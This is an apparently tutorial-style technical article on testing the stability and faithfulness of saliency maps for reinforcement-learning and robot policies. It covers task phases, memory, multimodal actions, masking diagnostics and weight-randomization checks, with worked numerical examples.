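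Near ties between action-values seem to be common in video games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that for an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, the best and second-best action-values differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single update of the weights during training changed the top-ranked action in about 9% of states for one standard Atari agent and 6% for another. A training method that widens the gaps between action-values reduced these changes. The experiment altered the weights rather than the image, so it doesn't show how often a flicker would change the top-ranked action, but it suggests that many states are close to a tie.

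Often a tie between actions is harmless. In the racing game Enduro, steering left or right makes little difference while the road is empty, and Wang and colleagues' map for the actions' advantages was nearly blank until a car was immediately ahead. A nearly blank map is correct on an empty road, but software that stretches every map to full brightness will make its tiny scores look as important as large ones, and their pattern may then jump from frame to frame. Using one brightness scale for the whole recording avoids this.

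### Task phases

A robot putting a cup in a cupboard has to find the cup first and the shelf later, so its saliency map should shift from the cup to the shelf.

The parts of the image an agent relies on can change suddenly. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although they had expected the place for the tunnel to stand out from early in the game. In their example, the value map was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later it became active at the far left of the wall, and it stayed active there for the next 70 frames.

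A bright region that lasts for 70 frames is unlikely to be a flicker. But this map explains the value estimate, so the agent may have predicted the reward from a tunnel before it started trying to make one. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) also points out that researchers arrive at such claims by reasoning backwards from the map and the behaviour to something inside the network that might have produced both, so the "mode" is a hypothesis.

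*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests the role of phases more directly, by hiding visual evidence from robot policies and counting how often they then fail. The benchmark covers three vision-language-action models and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop, on 40 simulated manipulation tasks. In one test, the researchers blacked out the camera images or replaced them with noise during a single phase of the task. This did less damage during the grasp than during the reach, the transport and the moments before placing. The pattern also depended on the model. Early corruption reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance more, whereas corruption after the grasp had a larger effect on π0 and LaWAM. Correct saliency maps for two policies may therefore differ even at the same moment of the same task.

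Corrupting the whole frame shows when a policy needs its cameras, but not which part of the image it needs. Other tests in *LIBERO-VPro* hid smaller areas. With the target object hidden to varying degrees, π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 97% normally. Hiding the gripper or the points of contact reduced success to 48%. When a different object took the target's usual place, success fell to 22%, which suggests that the policy often heads for a familiar location. A saliency map that is bright on the gripper and dim on the target may therefore be correct even if it looks wrong to an engineer. Success rates measure reliance only roughly, though, because a robot that briefly loses sight of the target may make a mistake, recover and still finish the task.

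*IMPACT-VLA*, which scores inputs by their effect on the task's outcome, found similar shifts between whole inputs. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera was relatively important early and the external camera gained importance towards the end. In another, the written instruction contributed most clearly at the start, followed by the wrist camera and the robot's joint readings.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of π0.5 in two-part tasks. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot. An average over tasks can hide this shift. The average overlap between the most-attended patches and the target objects (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.131 in the first half of the runs and 0.142 in the second.

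Splitting a run at its midpoint is also crude, since turning on the stove may take more or less than half the time. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines phases by physical events instead. Reaching ends four steps before the first command to close the gripper, transport begins once the held object has risen 3 mm, and placing begins with the object's last uninterrupted descent. A decoder could identify the phase from the part of the network that generates actions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, against 0.25 by chance. The network therefore contains this information, but the policy may not act on it.

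Maps can also change too little. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied agents that follow instructions such as walking past a pool table and then stopping in front of a television. Maps from an existing method, TAM, had an average cosine similarity of 0.968 between stages of the route, even though the relevant part of the instruction had changed.

Their own method starts from the attention weights between instruction words and image patches. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen action's logit with respect to that weight, and keeps the positive products. For each frame t it then computes μₜ, the average position of the highlighted words in the instruction, from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last. When the method explains the current frame T, each earlier frame gets a weight proportional to

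exp(−|μ_T − μₜ| / 0.25)

If μ is 0.9 (near the word "television") for the current frame and 0.2 and 0.85 for two earlier frames, the earlier frames get weights of 7% and 93%. The frame with μ = 0.2, which is associated with the pool table, then has little influence on the explanation of the decision to stop.

The new maps had a similarity of only 0.574 between stages. That alone doesn't make them better, since random maps would differ too. TAM's cosine similarity may be high for the same reason as in the cup-and-bottle example, since the top tenth of TAM's scores held only 13.5% of the total, compared with 10% for a completely even map.

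A masking test gives better evidence. Yao and colleagues masked the highlighted regions, measured how much the log probability of the chosen action fell, and subtracted the average effect of random masks. Their method scored 32.0 on one dataset, against 17.7 for the best existing method, but 28.5 against 27.8 on the other. Little of the gain on the first dataset came from the stage weighting. The method scored 26.6 without the weighting or a filter for isolated bright spots, and adding the weighting alone raised this to 27.8.

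A correct map should be fairly steady within a phase but may change abruptly when the next phase begins. A stability score averaged over a whole run also penalises these abrupt changes, so it's better to compare frames from the same phase.

### Memory and earlier frames

A saliency map can change even when the image does not. The model in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) receives one fixed image and plans a series of actions from it. After each action, a small recurrent network updates its memory of the actions so far. In a task of carrying a printer to a table, the map first highlighted the printer and the path to it, then highlighted the table after the pick-up. These are selected examples, but a change in the image cannot have caused the shift, because the image was fixed. The model's output depends on both the image and the memory, so a correct map must depend on both.

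Other policies receive several frames at once, usually so that they can detect motion. Take a policy that responds to a change in brightness at one pixel:

f = 5(n − o)

The gradient is 5 with respect to n, the pixel's value in the newest frame, and −5 with respect to o, its value in an older frame. A map of the newest frame alone leaves out the second gradient. Adding the two signed maps is worse, because the gradients cancel and the pixel disappears from the map.

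The evidence for an action can also move into an older frame. If a pedestrian is visible for one frame and then disappears behind a parked van, the pedestrian's pixels are in the older frame at the next step. The newest frame's map goes dark where the pedestrian was, even if the driving policy is still braking for the pedestrian. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the television, which may be visible in a recent frame but not in the current one when the agent decides to stop.

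Measuring how much memory contributes takes a separate test. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agent's memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a test for a policy that sees two frames taken eight steps apart. The researchers queried the policy once with the normal pair and once with the current frame in both places, as if nothing had moved. If the policy starts from the same random noise both times, any difference in the action comes from the earlier frame.

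A complete explanation of such a policy includes a map for every input frame and a score for the memory. An engineer who tests the stability of one map has to keep the other frames and the memory the same.

### Several valid actions

A robot that meets a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) explains that policies that predict a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of actions cannot represent two separate routes. A diffusion policy can represent both, since it turns random noise into an action over several steps and different starting noise can lead to different routes.

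Let c be the position of the pillar's centre and w the distance that the robot keeps from it, which depends on how wide the pillar looks. The two routes pass through the points

left: c − w

right: c + w

If the left and right routes are equally likely, their average is c, which runs straight into the pillar. A saliency map of this average is also misleading because it leaves out the pillar's width w, although both routes depend on it. The slope with respect to w is −1 for the left route and +1 for the right, so the average slope is zero.

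Explaining one sampled action at a time avoids the averaging, although two maps of the same frame may then explain different routes. Starting from the same noise usually helps, but if that noise is near the boundary between two routes, a slight change in the input can still switch the route. The same can happen when two actions are nearly tied. A correct explanation would give each route its own map and report the share of samples that take it. If a flicker moves that share from 51% to 49%, both maps should stay almost the same.

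It is unclear how often trained robot policies face such a choice within a single decision. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) found that a Gaussian closely approximated the actions of two large robot policies at each decision. For policies like these, a map of the average action may be adequate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that, in some cases, ordinary diffusion policies never took routes that human demonstrators had shown them. An engineer can check whether a policy faces such a choice by sampling a few dozen actions for one frame and seeing whether they form separate groups.

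Complete runs can differ even if the policy has only one group of actions to choose from at each decision. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, the Gaussian policy moved the objects in different orders in successful runs from the same starting point. Small random differences between actions had added up, which is possible because each action affects the next image.

### Diverging runs

When an agent acts in a closed loop, a small input change can alter its action, which alters the robot's position and thus the next camera image. A classifier labelling photographs has no such feedback, because a slight alteration to one photograph does not affect the next.

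Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast such differences grow. They changed the starting angle of a simulated walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The policy and the simulator contained no randomness, but the runs clearly separated after about 50 steps. The rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent λ. While the gap between two runs is small, it follows roughly

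gap(t) = gap(0) × exp(λt)

With a λ of 0.1 per step, for example, a shift of 0.01 pixels in the camera view would grow to 1.5 pixels after 50 steps and 18 pixels after 75. By then an object may have moved to a different patch of the saliency map.

Runs don't always diverge. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training algorithms that Young and Pugeault tested produced policies with a negative λ, so the runs came back together. All three produced diverging runs in the walking and running tasks. These policies received physical measurements rather than images, so the rates may differ for a policy that uses a camera.

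Suppose an engineer runs a robot once with normal images and once with slightly noisy ones, then compares the saliency maps at step 100. The robot may be holding the cup in one run and still reaching for it in the other. In that case the maps should differ, and their similarity doesn't measure stability. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* partly addresses this when it visually compares policies that start from the same state. It picks the frame times separately for each policy so that the stages of the task line up. The images still differ within a stage, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would still be unreliable.

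Engineers can avoid the problem by comparing maps on matched, recorded frames. They record the images and the policy's memory at each step of one run. For each recorded frame, they make a slightly changed copy and compute a map for each version, using the same memory, earlier frames, explained action and random noise. They then go on to the next recorded frame without carrying out the action that the policy predicts for the copy. If the input change lasts for many frames, as with a dirty lens, they also update the memory from the changed frames but keep the recorded scene the same.

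All camera images in a matched pair also have to come from the same moment. In a test with a real robot, *LIBERO-VPro* delayed one of two cameras by a single planning cycle, and π0.5 went from successfully picking up and placing an object in ten out of ten runs to only two. A small timing error in a recording can therefore be a large input change for the policy.

If the policy steers slightly further left on a changed frame, only a closed-loop run can show whether the car recovers or leaves the road, because the recorded frames don't show the effect of the new steering.

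## How to tell a change in the policy from a fault in the explanation

Suppose an engineer slightly alters a copy of a recorded frame, keeps the agent's memory and the random noise the same, and finds that the two saliency maps differ. Researchers have proposed several measures of this instability, most of which divide the change in the map by some other change. The divisor largely determines whether a high value counts against the explanation method or against the policy, so the ratio alone rarely shows which is responsible.

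### Stability as a ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, borrowed an idea from calculus, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If S(I) is the saliency map of an image I, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(I) = max ‖S(I) − S(I′)‖ / ‖I − I′‖

where the maximum runs over all images I′ within a small distance of I. The restriction to nearby images is there because nobody expects two unrelated images to have similar maps. For most explanation methods there is no formula for the maximum, so a program has to search for it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed the search 200 maps per image, or 40 for two slower methods, LIME and SHAP (a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling).

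The search found a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The change produced a very different gradient map but only moved the classifier's probability for its chosen class from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Across the experiments, methods that alter the input and rerun the network tended to be less stable than gradient methods.

The estimate partly measures how thoroughly the program searched, as the two-pixel network f = max(10x₁, 10x₂) shows. Between the images (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), the gradient map changes from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The maps are 14.1 apart and the images only 0.0028 apart, so the ratio is 5,000. For two images ten times closer to the kink, the ratio is 50,000, and it has no upper limit.

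The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores. An occlusion map of the same network, made with a black patch, goes from (0.02, 0) to (0, 0.02), and its ratio is 10. By this measure the occlusion map is 500 times as stable as the other map, although both shifted entirely from one pixel to the other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods, but even a comparison requires maps on a common scale.

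A worst case found by searching is also a strict standard for a camera under a flickering lamp. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) instead averages the change in the map over small random noise and converts the average into a score, where 1 means no change. The score depends on the measure used to compare the maps. In the cup-and-bottle example, the cosine similarity of 0.87 would suggest that the map changed little, while the rank correlation of −0.01 would suggest that it changed completely.

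### What goes in the denominator

Dividing by the change in the image assumes that a policy treats similar images similarly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that this is often false and that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They trained a small network to separate two circles of points, then moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the network computed it differently for some of the moved points, producing hidden-layer activations close to those of the other class.

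They therefore propose three measures with the same numerator, the percentage change in each score of the map:

max ‖(S(I) − S(I′)) / S(I)‖ / max(D, c)

Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the maximum covers only nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The measures differ in D:

- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input, ‖(I − I′) / I‖.
- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the activations h of a hidden layer, ‖(h(I) − h(I′)) / h(I)‖.
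- Relative output stability uses the change in the logits, ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖.

Despite the measures' names, a high value means an unstable map. Using percentage changes solves the problem of scale, but the percentage change is undefined for a pixel whose score was zero. This happens in the two-pixel network, where the second pixel's score rises from 0 to 10. Dividing the change by the length of the whole map avoids this problem and gives 1.41 for both the gradient map and the occlusion map.

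To see why the denominator matters, take some invented numbers. A flicker changes a robot's camera image by 1%, a hidden layer of its policy by 40%, its action by 0.1% and the saliency map by 50%. The three ratios are then

input: 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

representation: 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25

output: 0.5 / 0.001 = 500

The first ratio shows that a small change in the image had a large effect on the map, but not whether the policy or the explanation method caused it, because the map depends on both. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that if a model's outputs are likely to be close for nearby inputs, then several explanation methods, including SHAP and RISE, are guaranteed a certain degree of stability. If a RISE map changes sharply where the policy is demonstrably smooth, the method's sampling is therefore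 a likely cause. The theorem guarantees little stability where the policy is not smooth.

Dividing by the change in the hidden layer gives a ratio of 1.25, which suggests that the map merely followed a large change inside the policy. This test can be too lenient on the map, because later layers may ignore the part of the activations that changed, as when attention moves between two similar patches of wallpaper. The ratio may also be different for another layer.

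The ratio of 500 has the opposite bias. It counts every change that does not affect the action as instability of the map, including a real switch from one object to another. It is also arbitrary when the action does not change, because the denominator is then just c. The ratio would be 500 with c at 0.001 and 50,000 with c at 0.00001.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on three tables of personal data covering credit, bail and income. From each table they took 100 test points and made 50 slightly changed copies of each point. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method by the representation and output measures, but no method was completely stable. A row in these tables has far fewer input values than a camera image, so the ranking may not carry over to robots. A continuous robot action also has no predicted class to hold constant,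 so an engineer would have to decide how small a difference in movement counts as no change.

### A diagnosis in five steps

To find out whether the policy switched objects, an engineer has to interfere with the objects and watch the action. The following procedure does this after ruling out some simpler causes:

1. Compute the map of the original frame many times to measure the repeat-run variation.
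2. Fix the action to explain, and use the same one for both frames.
3. Apply the input change to a recorded frame.
4. Measure how much the map and the action change.
5. Mask the newly highlighted region in both frames and compare the effects on the action.

The steps combine published tests, but nobody appears to have validated the whole sequence. Validating it would require policies known in advance to rely on particular inputs, such as the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained to read hint pixels.

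The numbers in this example are invented. A robot reaches for a cup, and a bottle stands at the edge of the table. Frame A is a recorded camera image, and frame B is the same image, slightly dimmed. For each frame, the engineer adds up the saliency map's scores within each object. The cup's share of the total falls from 40% in frame A to 15% in frame B, while the bottle's share rises from 10% to 38%.

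**Repeat-run variation.** The engineer computes the map of frame A 50 times with new random masks, and the cup's share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the variation is similar for frame B, the difference between two single maps has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so random sampling is very unlikely to explain a 25-point drop.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use 50 runs in the same way to find out how much of a ranking is reliable. They estimate the distribution of each feature's score across the runs and measure how far the distributions of two features overlap. If both are bell curves with standard deviation σ and their centres are Δ apart, the separation is

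d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Complete overlap gives 0 and none gives 1. The earlier example of too few masks had true scores of 0.61 for the cup and 0.60 for the bottle. With 400 masks, σ is 0.01 and d is 0.55. With 10,000 masks, σ is 0.002 and d is 0.99. The measure that Conti and colleagues propose, k-stability, is the largest k for which the top k features all differ from one another by at least a chosen d.

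In the simulations, k fell as more features shared the same range of scores, so almost none of the ranking of single pixels will be reliable in an image with thousands of them. The method also assumes that features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Both are reasons to rank a handful of objects instead.

**The explained action.** Both maps have to explain the same action, as in the example of jumping and shooting. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, fix the action in their integrated-gradients maps for agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. These agents write out their next actions as a series of text tokens. The researchers keep the tokens y₁ to yₙ that the agent produced on the real image, and explain the average log probability of exactly those tokens:

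F = (1/n) Σ log P(yⱼ | input)

The agent might choose a different action on the intermediate images along the integration path, but F always refers to the original action. To compare frames A and B, the engineer would use frame A's tokens for both. For the robot arm, the equivalent is the movement along the direction the policy chose on frame A.

The starting noise also has to stay the same. *ε̃* (2026) studied this noise in π0, π0.5 and another robot policy, GR00T N1.7. The same noise pushed the action in similar directions under different conditions, and reversing the noise's sign tended to reverse the push. If frame B gets a new noise sample, the resulting change in the action could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the dimming. A single fixed sample also biases the action, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with several samples, including one and its negative.

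To change the input, the engineer dims the recorded frame without running the robot, as described for matched frames. Dimming several copies by different amounts shows whether the saliency map highlights the bottle regularly or only at one brightness, which a single copy cannot show.

The predicted movement is 20.0 mm forward on frame A and 20.1 mm on frame B. The engineer decided beforehand that differences below 0.5 mm do not matter for grasping a cup, so the action counts as unchanged even though the map has changed.

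Finally, the engineer masks the cup, the bottle and a patch of wall of about the same size, one at a time, in both frames. Each entry in the table below is the distance between the movements predicted with and without the mask. The last two columns show two possible results for frame B.

| Masked region (invented numbers) | Frame A | Frame B, if the policy switched | Frame B, if the map is wrong |
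|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6.0 mm | 0.8 mm | 5.9 mm |
| Bottle | 0.5 mm | 5.5 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Patch of wall | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |

The wall serves as a control, since even a mask on an irrelevant region may disturb the policy a little. If E is the effect of a mask, the change in reliance on the bottle is

[E_B(bottle) − E_B(wall)] − [E_A(bottle) − E_A(wall)]

If the policy switched to the bottle, the result is (5.5 − 0.4) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 5.0 mm. The map's move to the bottle is then accurate, and the engineer should worry about the policy. If the policy still uses the cup, the result is 0.1 mm and the map of frame B is misleading.

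If masking the cup alone and the bottle alone has little effect in either frame, the engineer should mask both together, because either cue may be enough.

### What can go wrong in the masking step

Missingness bias can distort the fifth step. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), even random masks changed a classifier's prediction while most of the image was still visible. In the example, this bias would cause a large effect when the patch of wall is masked. If masking the wall moved the robot's action by 5 mm, the 5.5 mm change from masking the bottle would be little evidence that the policy relies on the bottle.

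Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, apply a strict version of this control to a network that detects AI-generated photographs. They accept a map as an explanation only if deleting its highlighted region lowers the network's score more than deleting the regions highlighted in control maps made without using the network. The three control maps are random noise, a bright blob in the centre and an outline of the edges in the image.

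Kuturin and colleagues also found that the test works only if the network responds to the edits in a photograph. Their first detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no explanation method did measurably better than the random map. With a second detector, which detected more of the edits, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one. A robot policy may also hardly use its camera at certain moments, for example during a grasp. If masking the cup, the bottle or the wall has an equally small effect, the engineer learns that the action barely depends on any of them at that moment, but not which map is right.

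The check can also be circular when the explanation method itself uses masks. If the method blurs the bottle to compute the map and the engineer blurs it again to check the map, the check largely repeats the original measurement, including its artefacts. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test, which used blur for both the occlusion maps and the deletion. When they filled the deleted regions with the average colour instead, one family of methods switched between an apparent disadvantage and an advantage. It is therefore safer to check a blur-based map with a different fill, and better still to try two.

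*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists other choices that affect such tests, including the size of the masked pieces and whether the score refers to the predicted class or the correct one. For an agent, the corresponding choice is between measuring the effect on the action it chose and the effect on the action it should have chosen. The first is right for this diagnosis, which concerns what the policy relies on, not whether it acts well.

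A gradient map can also fail this test even when its gradients are correct. In the two-pixel network, masking the highlighted pixel with black lowers the output by only 0.4%, and masking the other pixel has no effect. This failure would show that the map is unsuitable for identifying which object the policy needs, but not that its gradients are wrong.

### The four combinations

In the example, the map changed but the action did not. A policy can take the same action while relying on a different object, so this combination does not prove that the explanation method is at fault, although the bull mastiff example might suggest that it does. The robot can move 20 mm towards the cup because it sees the cup, or because it sees the bottle, which always stood behind the cup in training. Only the masking step can show which object it relies on.

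Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a map should be stable when the model is not. Their example is a classifier that uses the object in every image, along with patches of background that vary from one image to the next. They suggest that a map for debugging should include the background, while a map meant to teach people about the object should show only what the model uses consistently. Checking a robot policy for faults is closer to debugging, so the map should change abruptly when the policy does.

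When the map and the action both change, the policy may well have switched objects, and the map may reflect that. But the two changes can also have separate causes. The dimming might make the robot misjudge the distance to the cup, which alters its movement, and also shift the bottle's colour further from the grey that the explanation method uses as a fill. The policy would then still rely on the cup, and the new bright spot on the bottle would be an artefact. Masking the bottle in both frames would reveal this too.

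When the action changes between two frames but the saliency map does not, the map may be wrong or right. It may be wrong because some methods, such as token norm, do not take the action into account. It may be right because a policy can rely on the same object in both frames but respond to it differently. For example, a policy that steers by the difference in brightness between two patches of road, f = 2(p − q), has the gradient map (2, −2) for every image, although its steering varies with p and q. If masking each object has about the same effect in both frames, the unchanged map is right.

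If neither the map nor the action changes between two frames, there is no visible reason to investigate, but this is only weak evidence that the map is good, since a map that is the same for every image would also pass. The policy could also switch from relying on one object to relying on another without changing its action, and the explanation method could be too crude to detect it. Masking the two or three main objects in a sample of such pairs can reveal these switches and takes only a few runs of the policy per frame.

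### A test on a robot policy

Zhang and colleagues compared changes in saliency maps with changes in action on π0.5. Their own explanation method, the Interventional Significance Score, is the random-mask method mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the intact frame and record the action.
2. Draw a 7 × 7 grid, keep each cell with probability p, hide the rest and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
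3. Replace the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the frame and run the policy again.
4. Calculate δ, the squared distance between the new action and the original one, and add it to the score of every hidden pixel.
5. After N masks, divide each score by N(1 − p), the number of times a pixel is hidden on average.

With mₖ(i) equal to 1 if mask k keeps pixel i and 0 if it hides it, the score is

S(i) = Σₖ δₖ (1 − mₖ(i)) / (N(1 − p))

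On average over the random masks, this equals the expected change in action when pixel i is hidden along with a random selection of other cells. Zhang and colleagues used N = 100 and p = 0.3, the setting that disturbed the action least. That criterion doesn't measure how repeatable the maps are, and the researchers don't report how much two maps of the same frame differ. One map took 5.18 seconds, against 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy, so 50 repeats for the first step of the diagnosis would take a little over four minutes. Computing maps only at intervals and interpolating between them can save time, but an interpolated map can't show a sudden jump, so the diagnosis needs a map computed on the frame itself.

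In the stability experiment described earlier, the score's maps before and after noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.995, between the figures for attention and token norm. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because each pixel's score also includes the effects of other cells hidden at the same time. Suppose that only one of the 49 cells matters and that hiding it always gives δ = 1. That cell has an expected score of 1, and every other cell has an expected score of 0.7, because the important cell is also hidden in 70% of the masks. Two such maps with different important cells still have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

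A value of 0.995 is therefore compatible with a complete switch from one cell to another. The exact figure depends on p, which the paper describes in one place as the probability of keeping a cell and in another as the masking ratio. If 30% of the cells were hidden, the similarity in this example would be 0.91. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that subtracting the average δ would not change the ranking of the cells, but it would lower the cosine similarity in the example to zero.

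The choice of episodes also made stable maps more likely. The experiment used only the 5% of episodes, about 200, in which noise over the whole image had changed the action least. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range, but the action hardly changed in these episodes, and a changed map could mean either a fault in the explanation or a switch in the policy.

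The average squared change in action was 0.002 for the Interventional Significance Score and for attention, but 0.011 for token norm. The explanation method doesn't affect the action, so with the same episodes and the same noise the three numbers should be equal. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the noise samples differed, in which case the three similarities are not strictly comparable.

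The larger changes in the second experiment were of three kinds: a new texture, a warped shape and blurred patches. Across the 1,000 episodes, the correlations between the change in the map and the change in the action were, in that order of texture, shape and patches or another that the study does not tie to each figure:

| Explanation method | Correlations with the change in action | Map similarity under noise |
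|---|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 | 0.995 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.959 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.999 |

An engineer who chose an explanation method by its stability alone would have picked token norm, which tracked the policy worst. But attention was the least stable of the three methods and came second in tracking the policy, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between stability and tracking.

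The Interventional Significance Score's lead is harder to interpret. It had the built-in advantage mentioned earlier, and the test chose which patches to blur with the same kind of random mask used to compute the scores. Attention and token norm both come from the image encoder, so they do not reflect much of what determines the movement. Even the best method's correlations leave about 40% to 60% of the variation unexplained.

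Like relative output stability, the experiment is also biased toward maps that change in proportion to the action. A method would lose points for correctly showing a switch between two objects that leaves the movement the same, or for a correct, steady map of the brightness policy. And a correlation over 1,000 episodes describes a general tendency, so it doesn't show whether the map of one particular frame is wrong.

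All these results come from a single model on simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the squared distance between actions may mislead when a policy has several valid routes. They also relate the share of the map that falls on nuisance regions to task success. Makowski and colleagues have since applied the score to four navigation models at 200 recorded decision points. Between 48% and 66% of the brightest 1% of pixels lay in regions that people had marked as important, compared with 42% to 52% for integrated gradients. These percentages measure agreement with human judgment, but if a policy relies on the wrong things, its map should disagree with that judgment.

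## Testing whether a map reflects what the trained policy uses

A test of faithfulness has to compare a saliency map with the policy, not with human judgment. Researchers do this by scrambling the policy's weights, hiding or revealing parts of the image in the order of the map's scores, and training networks with a deliberately planted fault. Most were not looking for unstable maps, and some of these tests give unstable maps excellent results.

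### Randomizing the weights

A map that reflects what a policy has learned should change when the policy loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then also those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. After each step, it computes a new map of the same image and compares it with the original. If the two still look alike, the map depends little on the replaced weights, and the method fails the test, as some gradient-based methods did.

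Huber and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the test to masking methods. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and used 1,000 game states from each. They compared maps by rank correlation, SSIM and the direction of edges. Since a scrambled network can produce the same pattern with reversed signs, they compared the scrambled network's map both as it was and multiplied by −1, and kept the higher similarity.

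Most of the methods passed. The clearest exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. Its maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the blur with black circles, which made hardly any difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, instead of all the logits together. The maps then depended far more on the output layer.

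They suspect that the original score measures a general disturbance of the outputs, and a short calculation supports this. Let Δh be the change that a mask causes in the last hidden layer, W the weights of the output layer, with one row for each of n actions, and w the row for the chosen action. The two scores are

all actions: ½ ‖WΔh‖²

chosen action: w·Δh

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², the first score averages ½ns²‖Δh‖². If masking the ball changes the hidden layer by a vector of length 3 and masking a brick changes it by a vector of length 1, the ball still scores nine times as high as the brick when averaged over random output layers. The chosen-action score averages zero for both, so the average difference between them disappears.

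Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that ignores the policy and returns random noise passes, because its maps differ on every run. Unstable methods therefore pass more easily. Suppose two RISE maps of the same frame and policy have a rank correlation of only 0.55 because too few masks were used, and scrambling the weights lowers it to 0.50. The 0.50 may look like a pass, but scrambling the weights accounts for only 0.05 of the drop from 1. An engineer needs to measure how much maps of the intact policy vary between runs before scrambling the weights.

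A failed test can also mislead, because much of a typical Atari frame is plain black, and covering black with black, or blurring it, doesn't change the frame. The score there is zero whatever the weights are, so two maps of the same frame share a dark background even if they come from unrelated networks. Huber and colleagues calibrated their measures on pairs of random maps, which have no shared background. Maps from two networks with different random weights would be a fairer comparison.

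Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found failures that this objection does not explain. They treated scrambled weights as a bug that a coding mistake could cause, and scrambled the weights of the image classifier VGG-16 from the top layer down. Maps from several methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, hardly changed as the upper layers became random. PatternAttribution is the method that passed all the shift tests of Kindermans and colleagues. Its maps therefore stayed stable both when the encoding changed harmlessly and when the network lost much of what it had learned.

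Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved why this happens. These methods pass scores down through the network by multiplying them with a matrix at each layer, and they combine contributions in a way that favours positive ones. A long product of positive matrices comes close to a matrix of rank one, u vᵀ. If r is the list of scores arriving from the upper layers, the map is then

u vᵀ r = (v·r) u

Because v·r is a single number, the upper layers can change the map's brightness but not its pattern u. For example, if every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), three layers turn the scores (1, 0) into (0.504, 0.496) and the scores (0, 1) into (0.496, 0.504).

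### Revealing the image in order of saliency

Deletion and insertion tests check whether a map highlights the right pixels, which the randomization test doesn't show. A deletion test hides the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's output falls. An insertion test starts from a fully hidden image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

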